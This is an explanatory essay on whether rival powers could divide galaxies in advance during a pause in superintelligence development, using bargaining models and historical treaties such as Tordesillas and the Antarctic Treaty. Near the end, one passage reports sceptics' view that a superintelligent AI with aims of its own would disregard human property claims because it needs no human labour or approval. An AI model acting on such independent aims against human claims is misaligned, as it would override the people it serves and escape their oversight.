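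Distant galaxies are different because they take so long to reach. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe sent there today could bring nothing back for five million years. A place can strengthen its owner during the pause only if a round trip takes less time than the pause lasts. This excludes everything more than 5,000 light years away if the pause lasts 10,000 years, and everything more than 500,000 light years away if it lasts a million. The longer pause would leave the whole Milky Way within range, but not Andromeda.

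The parties can safely divide everything beyond that distance in advance, because owning it doesn't change any party's military strength. For the solar system, and perhaps the nearest stars, they would need a separate agreement to leave the resources unused or to develop them at the same pace. Leaving out the solar system hardly reduces the total to be divided.

A market alone would not be enough to divide nearby resources. Future Timeline (2022) describes a proposal to rent out plots of the Moon, in which supply and demand would set the rents and tenants who improve the land would get rebates. Such a scheme could share the income widely, but the highest bidder would still get whatever strength the land provides. Its legality would also depend on how far the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation extends, which Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes as highly controversial.

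Even title to a distant galaxy can increase its owner's power now if the owner can sell it. A state that traded a thousand galaxies for factories would become stronger within a few years. To prevent this, the parties could let owners trade titles for other titles during the pause, but forbid them to trade titles for anything useful on Earth.

### Rules for setting the shares

Each party will compare the share it gets under a rule with what it could get without an agreement. In the earlier example, state A needs at least 50% and its rival at least 30%, so A would reject a rule that gave it 20%, however fair the rule looked. Weaker states and individuals elsewhere could share at most the remaining 20%.

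Very cautious powers would leave much more for everyone else. At even odds in Moorhouse's model, they could in principle give away nearly all of the 98% surplus and still prefer the deal to a contest.

| Rule | Likely to sign | Likely to refuse | How to gain a larger share before the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal between states | Small states | Great powers and populous states | Split into several states |
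| By population | Poor, populous states | Rich states with few people | Add people |
| By present wealth | Rich states and individuals | The poor, and those who expect to become rich | Hoard assets |
| By present power | Strong states that expect to decline | Weak states, and rising ones that doubt anyone would fight | Arm |
| By lottery | Those who expect little otherwise | Strong states that fear losing | Enter under several names |
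| By auction | Rich parties that care about the distant future | The poor, unless they share the proceeds | Hoard money |
| Tradeable titles for each person | Most individuals | Governments that expect more for themselves | Add people |

Equal shares would give each of the 193 members of the United Nations about 100 million galaxies. Liechtenstein would have about 2,600 for every inhabitant, while India would have one for every 14 people. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* reports a similar complaint from James Bennett, who called the international division of radio frequencies a terrible way to divide a commons because giving every country one slot leaves small nations with large amounts of bandwidth. The few states able to break a pause would have little reason to accept half a percent each.

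Dividing by population would give the United States about 4% and China about 17%. With logarithmic utility and the stakes in Moorhouse's model, both would prefer these shares to a contest if the American chance of winning was between about 19% and 65%. With square-root utility and even odds, each would need about a quarter of the total to prefer a division, so both would refuse these shares. A state willing to accept 4% rather than face a contest would still bargain for more.

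Dividing by present wealth instead of population would reverse the order of many states. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and India less than a twentieth. Some people expect wealth to determine the shares even without a treaty. *On Owning Galaxies* describes a belief among serious thinkers that shares in OpenAI will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, and argues that these thinkers take for granted that property rights will survive the arrival of very powerful AI.

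Shares based on present power come closest to what each side could get by fighting, so they are the most likely to satisfy every state that could break the pause. A rising state might also sign if it believed its rival would otherwise attack. But power is hard to measure without a war, and a rule that rewards it encourages everyone to arm before the shares are set. The parties could avoid this arms race by using figures from a past year, but the older the figures, the less they would reflect what each side could now get by force.

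A single lottery for the whole universe would bring back the gamble that an early agreement is meant to remove, but separate draws for many small parcels would avoid nearly all of it. Suppose ten billion people have equal chances in every draw. If each draw is for one galaxy, people will win two on average, but about 14% will win none. If each draw is for one star, everyone will win about 100 billion, typically within about 300,000 of the average. States could use the same draws with unequal numbers of tickets. Another rule would then set the size of each state's share, and the lottery would decide only which places it got.

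An auction also assigns places, taking bidders' preferences into account. If buyers spent every asset on Earth, roughly $500 trillion, on 20 billion galaxies, the average price per galaxy would be $25,000. Poor states would object less if everyone received an equal share of the proceeds. Alternatively, all parties could bid with equal amounts of an artificial currency, which would let them express their preferences without giving the rich an advantage.

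Giving titles to individuals initially produces the same total for each country as dividing by population, but citizens, rather than governments, decide what to do with their shares. In a state that controls its citizens closely, this difference might not last long.

### The allocation in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, combines several of these rules. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people divide space. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says on Astral Codex Ten that the team left this material out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

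Everyone receives tickets for parcels of space. According to a comment under the Alignment Forum announcement *AI 2040 Plan A*, each person's tickets are worth on average a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The AI company Opper has published a similar hypothetical, which does not mention *AI 2040*. In it, parcels get larger with distance, and each person has a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting each star in the Milky Way and each distant galaxy. Since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, each person could expect to win at least ten of them, as well as two galaxies.

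According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, owners can then sell their claims for assets on Earth, so some people buy up other people's galaxies and the final distribution reflects the distribution of wealth before AGI. One plan in the epilogue reserves a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement suggests a waiting period before people may sell. It also discusses releasing 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on.

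This combination could attract both rich and poor, since people who care little about distant galaxies could sell their shares and people who care a great deal could buy them. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The scenario gives some support to this doubt, because its citizens receive a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few would need the money. The same commenter did not want religious fundamentalists to own large parts of the universe. Another replied that agreements to live and let live had worked better than fighting over religion, and that the scenario's bans on slavery and torture would apply everywhere.

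*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, expects holders to sell their shares of cosmic resources and compares this to the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in the companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the companies. The post argues that such an outcome would be unjust and proposes a thousand-year ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against cosmic shares. The ban would also stop states from trading distant galaxies for power now. But it would prevent exchanges that benefit both sides, which a ban only on selling shares for earthly assets would still allow.

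Releasing space in stages would weaken an advance division unless the parties also settled in advance who would get the later stages. Suppose state A gets 55% of whatever the parties divide before the pause and can expect at most 40% of the rest afterwards. A can get 50% by fighting today. If f is the fraction they divide in advance, A will wait only if

0.55f + 0.4(1 − f) ≥ 0.5,

which means that f must be at least two-thirds. A first release of 10% falls far short of this. The post on LessWrong would leave even more undecided. It suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now, and assigning each later shell of 1,000 light years through some future competition or civic process. Nearly all of the reachable universe would then remain open to whoever was strongest when its turn came.

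The allocation in *AI 2040* also has a different purpose from an advance division. It happens after superintelligent AIs have solved whatever philosophical problems they can. By then, the United States and China have spent years developing AI under a common limit and restricting AI-assisted growth to zones that all parties monitor. They have also given AIs the final say over their nuclear weapons. The scenario therefore shows how people might allocate galaxies once the balance of power is under control, but it provides little evidence that an allocation would keep rivals from breaking a pause.

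### Galaxies of unequal value

Two shares with the same number of galaxies can differ greatly in value. Ord points out that a traveller who goes more than about 8 billion light years, halfway to the reachable limit, can never come back or even send a message home. Seven-eighths of the reachable volume is beyond that point. A state that wants to remain part of one civilisation might therefore value most galaxies very little, while one that only wants as many happy beings as possible might not mind where they live.

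Such differences make trade worthwhile. *Afterwards*, a short story on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, imagines a world that leaves a third of the reachable galaxies alone because they have at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life. It divides the rest equally among twelve billion people before a long period of reflection and trade. A group called the Psychonauts, who seek bliss and are in no hurry, end up with almost half of the most distant galaxies available, presumably because other people traded them for something closer.

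If two parties want equal shares but do not trust each other's valuations, one can divide the galaxies into two bundles and let the other take the one it prefers. This gives the first party a strong incentive to make the bundles equally valuable by its own standards. With more parties or unequal shares, it would be simpler to give each party galaxies at the same mixture of distances. For example, they could divide the sky as seen from Earth into sectors and give each party everything in its sector. On the largest scales, matter is spread fairly evenly in all directions, so a party with 55% of the sky would get about 55% of the distant galaxies. Nearby matter is spread less evenly, so separate draws would work better there.

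### Places that nobody has surveyed

A treaty could not simply list what each party owns, because nobody has catalogued 20 billion galaxies. Astronomers also see them as they used to be. Light now arriving from a galaxy near the limit of what we could reach left it roughly ten billion years ago, and the galaxy may since have merged with another or used up much of its gas.

Defining boundaries by ordinary distance would not work either, because the expansion of space keeps changing those distances. Cosmologists use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion and so stays roughly constant between two groups of galaxies. A treaty could draw its boundaries in comoving coordinates and assign each group of galaxies as a unit, since gravity holds its members together. The Milky Way, for example, belongs to a group with 54 other members.

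Defining shares as percentages of whatever turns out to be reachable would be safer still. If the standard cosmological model is wrong, or probes are slower than expected, the total may change a great deal, but each party will still own the same proportion. The parties would then have to match percentages to places after the pause. They should agree on the method beforehand, because otherwise the stronger side could use any decisions left open to take the best galaxies.

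### Parties that split, merge or appear later

No state is likely to keep its current form for 10,000 years. If every state received an equal share, any split or merger before the treaty's cut-off date would change the division. If one of 193 states split in two, its people's combined share would rise from 0.52% to 1.03%, and two states that merged would lose almost half of their combined share. A fixed list of owners would remove the incentive to split or avoid merging, but the treaty would still have to specify who inherits when an owner breaks up. Otherwise several successor governments might claim the same galaxies.

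New people create a similar problem. If the treaty gives titles only to people alive at its signing, everyone born later has to inherit or buy them. If newcomers receive new titles, existing owners' shares shrink and groups have a reason to multiply. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* expected people to exploit later rounds of allocation by cloning themselves. The post's author suggested counting all clones of a person as one owner, but that rule gets harder to apply if the clones live apart for thousands of years and come to want different things.

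The parties could instead keep a reserve for newcomers and fix its size at the start. Like the shares of weaker states, this reserve would have to come out of the surplus.

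## If one side becomes much stronger, why would it respect the division?

An advance division gives each side titles to galaxies that nobody possesses. When two people who distrust each other make a deal about money, each can deposit it with a third party, who pays it out according to the terms, but nobody can deposit a galaxy they don't yet hold. When the pause ends, a much stronger side that could take more than its agreed share has no selfish reason to stop there.

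Moorhouse's case for settling early depends on promises being kept. He argues that the weaker side can pay the leader to settle now, and cites the Coase theorem, which says that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that this reasoning extends to politics, because those who hold power cannot bind their own future actions when no outside agency can force them to keep a promise. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, likewise argue that if nobody can enforce a peace treaty, one side may exploit it later, which makes war more likely.

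A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports Acemoglu's view. Players reached better outcomes overall when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more than others. However, great powers have no equivalent of the laboratory rules that make players' commitments binding.

### New terms without a fight

The stronger side may never have to break the treaty, because it can demand a new one. Suppose the two sides in Moorhouse's model have even odds of winning a war and agree to take 5,000 of the 10,000 units each, but one later has a 99% chance of winning. That side would then fight rather than accept less than 9,120 units, or about 91%, while the weaker side would accept slightly more than 1 unit to avoid fighting. Both would therefore prefer to avoid war by signing a new treaty that gives the stronger side between 91% and 99.99%. The weaker side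 might keep 880 units if it can make the final offer, but it will keep only one or two if the stronger side can.

When the leader is less dominant, the old treaty still protects the weaker side because it changes what happens if talks fail. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning a contest. Without a prior division, failed talks would lead to that contest, and Nash's bargaining solution would give the leader about 88% of the resources. With an equal division in force, failed talks leave each side with 5,000 units. The leader values a contest at only 3,981 units, so it would not carry out a threat to start one, and a weaker side that knows this can refuse to renegotiate.

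This protection ends abruptly once the leader's chance of winning exceeds about 92.5%, because the leader would then rather fight than keep half, which makes its threat credible. If the leader makes the final offer, a rise in its chance of winning from 92% to 93% could cut the weaker side's share from 5,000 units to about 2.

A treaty with an expiry date would be even easier to revise. Forethought warns that the new terms would reflect the balance of power at the time, and that parties who knew the date might race to be strongest by then. This follows from Tomasik's view that power inevitably shapes compromises.

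### Why the weaker side may still strike first

As Powell explains in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), a state's growing strength undermines its promise to respect a division of territory. In the example of the declining power, state A could get 0.5 of the prize by fighting today, and the treaty promises it 0.55. But by the end of the pause, its rival could get 0.6 by fighting, while the treaty gives the rival only 0.45. If A expects the rival to demand new terms, it can hope for at most 0.4 after the pause, and only 0.2 if the rival bargains hard. Both are less than the 0.5 it could get by fighting today, so the treaty has not removed A's reason to break the pause.

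Forethought points out that a deal does not have to be certain to work, because the parties may accept some risk of failure if the terms are good enough. The risk that A could accept is easy to work out. Let k be the probability that the rival honours the division, and suppose the rival leaves A with 0.2 if it doesn't. A waits if

0.55k + 0.2(1 − k) ≥ 0.5,

which means that k must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. If a more generous rival would still concede 0.4, A needs to be only about 67% confident.

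A larger title would lower the confidence A needs, but it would also give the rival more reason to cheat. Suppose A's title covers 0.7 of the prize, the most the rival would accept today. A then needs to be only 60% confident, even if the rival bargains hard. But the rival's title covers just 0.3, and the rival could double its share by fighting.

### How large an advantage is enough?

In Moorhouse's model, a party that holds s units under the division and has a probability p of winning a contest does better to break the division if 4p > log₁₀ s. The next table shows the chance of winning above which a party would break the division, and compares this model with linear utility and with a war that destroys 30% of the total. The figures are calculated from Moorhouse's set-up and do not appear in his paper.

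| Share under the division | Logarithmic, nothing destroyed | Logarithmic, 30% destroyed | Linear, nothing destroyed | Linear, 30% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 92.5% | 96% | 50% | 71% |
| A tenth | 75% | 78% | 10% | 14% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 52% | 1% | 1.4% |

An equal division between two very cautious states can therefore survive a large shift in power, even if nobody enforces it. Suppose A's chance of winning a war falls from 60% to 30% during the pause, and both states have logarithmic utility. Without a division, A does better to attack at once, because a rival that bargains hard will leave it with about 16 units. With an equal division in force, attacking with a 70% chance of winning is worth only 631 units to the rival, so it keeps its 5,000 and A can safely wait.

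The division is even safer if war would destroy some of the resources. If it would destroy half of the 10,000 units, the winner would get 5,000, so a party that already holds 5,000 would gain nothing by fighting, even if it were certain to win. A party that holds only a tenth would still gain from a certain win unless war destroyed at least nine-tenths of the total.

But a war on Earth could hardly damage distant galaxies. It could delay settlement, but at the rate of loss Ord estimates, the delay would make very little difference. A war would have to create a serious risk that nobody survived to settle the galaxies before it reduced the value of cosmic resources by 30%. A cautious power would fear such a risk more than a guaranteed loss of the same average size. If such a power held half the resources and regarded extinction as no worse than defeat, it would refuse any war with more than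 about a 7.5% risk of extinction, even if it was otherwise sure to win.

With linear utility and no destruction, a power keeps to the division only while its share is at least as large as its chance of winning. To remain safe, the division would have to change with the balance of power, but the weaker side signed it to prevent such changes. If both sides would lose something by fighting, each will accept a share somewhat below its chance of winning. In A's case, A's share must be between 0.5 and 0.7 today to keep either side from preferring to fight. After the pause, it must be between 0.2 and 0.4, so no fixed share satisfies both sides at both dates.

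Even for cautious powers, the rules most generous to the weak are the easiest to overturn. Equal shares for all 193 members of the United Nations would give the United States about 52 of the 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility, the United States would break the division once its chance of winning everything exceeded about 43%. Dividing by population would give it about 4% of the units and raise the threshold to about 65%. An advance division is therefore least secure when the shares differ most from the later balance of power, which is when the weaker parties most need it.

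It is hard to say how often a power would gain such an advantage. Powell earlier suggested that uneven economic growth shifts military power too little to cause wars through a commitment problem, though he thought it extremely hard to find plausible figures for such simple models. His suggestion is less reassuring during a pause, because the parties have little to compensate one another with and slow shifts can add up.

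### Taking galaxies without attacking anyone

The thresholds in the table assume that a party can break the division only by risking everything in a contest, but it might not have to. If the galaxies are empty, it could send probes into its rival's part of the sky and leave the rival to decide whether to start a war over them. Baliga and Sjöström note that the best bargaining strategy may involve taking a calculated risk of war, for example by creating a fait accompli (a change that the other side would have to fight to reverse).

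Caution then makes the division easier to break. A power with logarithmic utility would value a war at even odds the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If a rival settled 4,800 of that power's 5,000 units, the power would still rather keep the remaining 200 than fight. The rival is just as afraid of war, so either side could do this to the other. The side that could launch probes faster would have the advantage, and the pause would turn into the race that the division was supposed to prevent.

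Powers with linear utility would defend their titles more readily than very cautious ones. Suppose two linear powers hold half each, have even odds of winning a war, and would each lose 0.1 of the total by fighting. War is then worth 0.4 of the total to each, so either would fight rather than give up more than a fifth of its share. Very cautious powers are unlikely to attack first or to retaliate, while linear powers are more likely to do both. The division is safest if each side believes the other would fight to defend its titles but would not risk war to gain more.

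### Would the stronger side want the rest?

A party might also leave its rival's share alone because it already has enough. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which strength replaces property rights. The stock of goods is fixed, people are ranked by strength, and anyone can take what a weaker person has without any loss to themselves. The strongest person ends up with the bundle they like best, the next strongest with the bundle they like best from what remains, and so on, regardless of who held the goods beforehand.

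The weak can still get something in this model because each person can consume only a limited amount. In one example, there are as many houses as people and nobody can use more than one, so even the weakest person gets a house. Without a limit on consumption, the strongest would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit on the grounds that people can physically consume only so much. But they concede that the desire for wealth has no such limit, since people also want it for status, display and influence over what others get.

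Tomasik expects many people to be satisfied with very little on a cosmic scale. A state full of such people would not need its rival's galaxies. But it would have little to lose by taking them if victory were certain, and some of its members might want them.

Suppose a state values two things. One is a comfortable life for its citizens, which any sizeable share would secure and total defeat would destroy. The other is owning as many galaxies as possible, with each worth as much as the last. Let C be the value of comfort divided by the value of owning every galaxy. If the state holds half the galaxies and war would destroy nothing, it will break the division when

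p(C + 1) > C + 0.5.

If comfort is worth as much as all the galaxies together, the state will break the division when its chance of winning exceeds 75%. The threshold rises to 95% if comfort is worth nine times as much, and to 99.5% if it is worth 99 times as much. Having enough makes the state reluctant to gamble, but however much it values comfort, it will fight once its chance of winning is close enough to certain.

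Growing wealth could make a state less satisfied with its share, because once it has met all the needs that a modest share can meet, its only remaining wants may be those without a limit. People whose ideology treats expansion as a duty would have such wants from the start, as would a ruler who enjoys dominating others. They would only have to control the stronger side when it had a good chance of winning, not persuade a whole civilisation.

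Moral reflection could have the same effect. A state might have logarithmic utility when it signs the division, then conclude after centuries of philosophy that a second galaxy full of happy people matters as much as the first. Its threshold for breaking an equal division would then fall from about 92.5% to 50%. If it believed its rival's galaxies would stay empty, it might even think it had a duty to take them.

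### Reputation and punishment

Governments often keep treaties because they would lose trade and trust if they broke them. Forethought argues that these losses would not deter a power that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its agreement, because nobody could then impose them on it.

Powell's analysis helps explain when reputation works. In a game that repeats forever under unchanging conditions, players who care enough about the future can keep cooperating because each can punish the other later. Powell's condition for a breakdown never holds there, since nobody's power changes. But a large shift in power from one round to the next can leave one player unable to punish the other.

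He describes a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which two political parties hold office at random and can overturn each other's policies. In each period, a party earns 1 if only its own policy is in force, 0 if only its opponent's is, and, say, 0.6 if both are. If the parties always overturn each other's policies, each party's average payoff equals the fraction of the time it holds office. A patient party therefore does better to leave its opponent's policy alone if it expects to hold office less than 60% of the time, but to overturn it if it expects to hold office 80% of the time. A party with a decisive strategic advantage resembles one that expects to hold office forever.

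The weak party in de Figueiredo's model also has a reason to act early. If it is in office, it expects to lose power soon, so it will give something up to make its policy hard to reverse. He found evidence of this in American politics. Fiscal conservatives in a weak political position were significantly more likely than those in a strong one to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor reject individual items of spending. A declining power could similarly protect its position by launching probes before the pause began.

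Sanctions, like payments during the pause, have the least effect on patient governments. A government that values the distant future as highly as the present would readily accept losing all trade on Earth to gain half of the reachable universe.

Breaking the division is riskier if several strong powers remain. In *The Curse of Wealth and Power*, Piccione and Rubinstein identify situations in which a stronger person ends up poorer than a weaker one, because people who seize wealth become targets for anyone strong enough to take it. Rivals that are each weaker than the leader could also deter it if it had to defeat all of them. Suppose a power with logarithmic utility holds half of the resources, must beat two rivals to take the rest, and has an independent 95% chance of beating each. Its chance of taking everything is about 90%, which is too low to justify breaking the division.

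### Respect for law

A leader might keep the division simply because it believes in keeping promises. With logarithmic utility and an equal division, this would require only a modest sacrifice. Going from half of the universe (5,000 units) to all of it is worth the same as going from 10 units to 20, and about a ninth as much as the leader's gain from its original 10 units to 5,000. The leader might well give up that last doubling to keep its word, even if it were certain to win. A leader that held only a hundredth of the universe, by contrast, would have to give up a hundredfold increase.

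The stronger side would have to respect the division for as long as the pause lasts. Suppose that in each generation there is a 1% chance that the stronger side has a leader willing and able to break the division. If the risks are independent, the division has less than a 2% chance of lasting 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. For A to be 86% confident that its rival would honour the division for that long, the risk would have to be about 1 in 2,600 per generation.

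Similar doubts apply to the belief that people will one day be able to trade shares in AI companies for galaxies. Sceptics argue that property rights are only records that someone has to enforce, and that a much stronger party could ignore them. Wealth did not protect the Aztecs from the Spanish. Sceptics think a superintelligent AI with aims of its own would have even less reason to respect human claims, since it would not need human labour or approval.

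Others think property rights might survive if the most powerful AIs continued to follow human instructions. Anyone who tried to seize everything would probably need help from officials, engineers and investors, many of whom would own property and want to keep it. Cancelling all titles could also start a dispute among the winners over what should replace them. Recognising the existing titles might be easier, and property rights have often helped people avoid fighting.

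These are good reasons for powerful people to respect one another's property, but weaker reasons for them to respect the property of people whose help nobody needs. A group that gained control of the most powerful AIs might divide cosmic resources among its own members and enforce every boundary, while giving nothing to the other side. Property rights would survive as an institution, but many of the titles granted in an advance division would be worthless.

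Private titles add further uncertainty. Forethought imagines the United States giving each citizen a tradable "star credit", a claim to a fraction of the stars that the government has committed to defend. An American court might settle a dispute between two citizens over such a credit, but it could not stop China from taking the stars if China became strong enough to do so. If the United States became the stronger side, foreign title holders would depend on its government to respect their claims as well as those of its own citizens.

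## Have powers divided unclaimed territory in advance, and did the division last?

States have several times divided land or sea they did not yet occupy. In most of the well-known cases, the territory eventually went to whoever occupied it and was hard to remove, regardless of the agreed line. Agreements that postponed or banned claims have lasted better, but they cover places where hardly anyone could yet make money.

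### A line through the Atlantic

In 1493, after Columbus's first voyage, Pope Alexander VI granted Spain the lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal objected. Both sides had some bargaining power, because Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*. In June 1494 they agreed at Tordesillas to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would own whatever lay to the east of it and Spain whatever was to the west.

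No later treaty comes as close to an advance division as the one signed at Tordesillas in 1494. The text in the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* covers both lands already discovered and lands "to be found and discovered hereafter", and assigns them to each crown forever. Each side promised to send no ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If one side's ships found land across the line, that side had to give it to the other. The two crowns also asked the Pope to censure anyone who broke the agreement.

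The line soon caused problems in Asia. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* puts it at about 46°37′ west, but notes that the treaty did not specify how to find the exact meridian, and navigators could not yet measure longitude reliably. According to a note published by the Habele Institute, the Portuguese court also had not realised that moving the line west in the Atlantic might cost it land in Asia if anyone extended the line around the globe.

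Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, the islands that supplied Europe's cloves, in 1521, and Spain and Portugal both claimed them. Experts from both countries met in 1524 but could not agree. Charles V of Spain needed money for his wars, so at Zaragoza in 1529 he sold his claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats and accepted a second line, 297.5 leagues east of the islands. If Guampedia places the Atlantic line correctly, that line continued on the other side of the globe at about 133° east. The Moluccas are at about 127° east, so Portugal would have paid for islands already on its side. Portugal could not prove this, and Spain was strong enough to press a doubtful claim.

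Spain then ignored the new line by settling the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side. Its settlers arrived in 1565, and a Portuguese blockade three years later failed to drive them out. In South America, Portugal crossed the line set in 1494. By the mid-eighteenth century, its missionaries, traders and slave raiders had moved up the Amazon, in places more than 2,000 kilometres beyond that line.

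Spain and Portugal abandoned both lines in the Treaty of Madrid in 1750. With some exceptions, each would keep what it occupied, so Spain kept the Philippines and Portugal kept most of the Amazon. As one exception, Portugal agreed to exchange a port for seven Spanish missions, whose Guaraní inhabitants fought a war against the transfer. The two countries cancelled the treaty in 1761, but a new one in 1777 restored many of its boundaries.

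Spain was the larger power in 1750, so overall strength does not explain why Portugal did so well. Portugal had people in the Amazon basin, where Spain had very few, and Spain would have had to fight to remove them from land it had not found worth settling. A power that sends probes into empty galaxies assigned to its rival would likewise leave the rival to choose between fighting for them and giving them up.

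The states that never signed the treaty were a bigger problem. Francis I of France asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. France, England and the Netherlands founded colonies on land that the treaty had assigned to Spain, and the Dutch began to take the Moluccas from Portugal in 1605. The Pope's censures did not deter Protestant states or even Catholic France. Miyamoto (2013), in *Internationalism in Spaceflight*, writes that other countries ignored the arrangement as soon as they could, and that the world's roughly 450 million non-Europeans did not know it existed.

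The treaty still had some effect on its signatories. Portugal did not contest Mexico or Peru, and Spain mostly left Portugal's route around Africa alone. For several decades, each had more territory than it could occupy, which made the other's half less tempting. They were also neighbours with strong reasons to stay at peace in Europe, so we can't tell how much of their restraint was due to the treaty.

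### Twenty-two months in eastern Europe

On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a ten-year non-aggression treaty, the Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact. A secret protocol divided the countries between them into spheres of influence. It split Poland along the rivers Narew, Vistula and San. Finland, Estonia and Latvia went to the Soviet side and Lithuania to the German side, and Germany recognised a Soviet interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania. This land was not unclaimed, because it all belonged to independent states, but neither power held it yet.

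Germany and the Soviet Union started changing the terms almost immediately. In September 1939 Germany exchanged most of Lithuania for a larger part of Poland. In June 1940, while the German army was fighting in France, the Soviet Union occupied the strip of Lithuania that Germany had kept. It also took northern Bukovina, a part of Romania that the protocol did not mention. In January 1941 the Soviet government paid Germany 7.5 million dollars in gold for the Lithuanian strip.

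The balance of power had changed by the time Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years into their ten-year pact. The defeat of France had freed most of the German army, and the Soviet army's poor performance against Finland had convinced German planners that they could beat it quickly. They also expected it to grow stronger as it re-equipped. By the end of the war, the Soviet army had retaken most of the territory assigned to the Soviet Union in 1939.

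Germany's behaviour fits Fearon's account of preventive war, but Hitler had wanted to conquer land in the east since the 1920s and would probably have broken the agreement whenever he thought he could win. The case is therefore weak evidence about governments that sign in good faith, and better evidence that a party can hide such aims when it signs, or that its rival may sign anyway to gain time.

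### Zones at sea

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 divided much of the ocean's wealth before most countries could exploit it. Each coastal state received an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign ships may sail through the zone, but only the coastal state may decide who takes its fish, oil and minerals. These zones cover more than a third of the ocean.

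Most of these zones have held up well. Kiribati, which has about 120,000 people and no navy, controls fishing in an area larger than India, and much richer countries pay for access. The convention also suited many powerful countries. The United States has never joined it, but proclaimed its own 200-mile zone in 1983 and has one of the largest in the world.

In the South China Sea, the balance of power changed greatly after the states had accepted the rules. China ratified the convention in 1996, when its economy was roughly ten times the size of the Philippine one. By 2016 it was roughly 35 times as large, and China had built an artificial island with a runway on Mischief Reef, inside the zone the Philippines claimed. The Philippines brought a case under the convention in 2013, and in July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across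 most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights at Mischief Reef and elsewhere.

China refused to take part in the case, declared the award null and void, and kept its base on the reef. The Philippines had a legally binding ruling, but no court could send ships to enforce it. China stayed in the convention, did not reject economic zones in general, and still relies on the same rules elsewhere. A strong state can apparently break a division where it badly wants something while still supporting it elsewhere.

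In 2014 another tribunal awarded Bangladesh about 19,500 of the 25,600 square kilometres of sea that it disputed with India in the Bay of Bengal. Unlike China, India accepted the result, although its economy was more than ten times as large as Bangladesh's and it could probably have kept the territory it gave up. India had less at stake than China, with no bases in the area and no sweeping historic claim to defend, and a settled boundary made it easier to explore for gas.

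### Freezing claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. In 1959 these nine states and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which left ownership unresolved. Under Article IV, no state has to give up its claim or recognise another's, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim.

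That last rule matters most for a pause in space, because countries have less reason to rush to build bases if a base cannot improve their title. Presence in Antarctica still has value, though, since states that joined the treaty later must carry out substantial research there to get a vote. The rule also doesn't settle how Antarctica would be divided if the treaty ended, so a claimant whose power is declining has no guarantee against losing out.

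The Antarctic Treaty has survived large changes in power. The Soviet Union collapsed, and China and India became voting members in the 1980s. Argentina and the United Kingdom fought over the Falkland Islands, just north of the treaty area, in 1982, and both stayed in the treaty. Since 1991, thirty years after the treaty came into force, any voting member has been able to call a conference to review it, but none has done so.

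Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023), in *One Small Step*, partly credit the treaty's success to its members' habit of updating it, especially on the environment. After people began to take the prospect of Antarctic oil and minerals seriously, the members negotiated a convention in 1988 to regulate mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. The most important update came in 1991, when the members signed a protocol that bans mining. From 2048, any voting member can ask for a review of the ban.

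So when Antarctica seemed likely to become more valuable, the treaty's members added to its restrictions by banning mining. This is some evidence that they valued the arrangement for its own sake. But nobody had found a deposit worth mining under the ice, so they gave up little.

### Why the ban on claims in space has lasted

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids territorial claims entirely, which goes further than freezing them. More than 110 countries have ratified the treaty, including all the major spacefaring ones. Two years after it came into force, the United States landed people on the Moon, when no other state could. The astronauts planted a flag, but their government claimed no territory.

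Miyamoto's paper tries to explain this restraint. Political scientists of the realist school expect strong states to ignore rules that hold them back, and the United States was far ahead of other countries in space for long periods. Miyamoto attributes the treaty's survival to features of spaceflight. Projects are expensive and take decades, private companies want customers in many countries, and international projects tie national programmes together. He also argues that institutions become harder to replace the longer they exist.

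His history also supports a simpler explanation. Congress began cutting NASA's budget within months of the first landing, because politicians had wanted to beat the Soviet Union and had little interest in the Moon beyond that. Miyamoto concludes that the realist argument holds only when the rewards are close enough for policymakers to care about them. Bleddyn Bowen, a professor of astropolitics at Durham University, makes a similar point in Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* article. He says nobody knows the extent of the Moon's resources or has an affordable way to extract them, so the stakes have been too low to force a solution.

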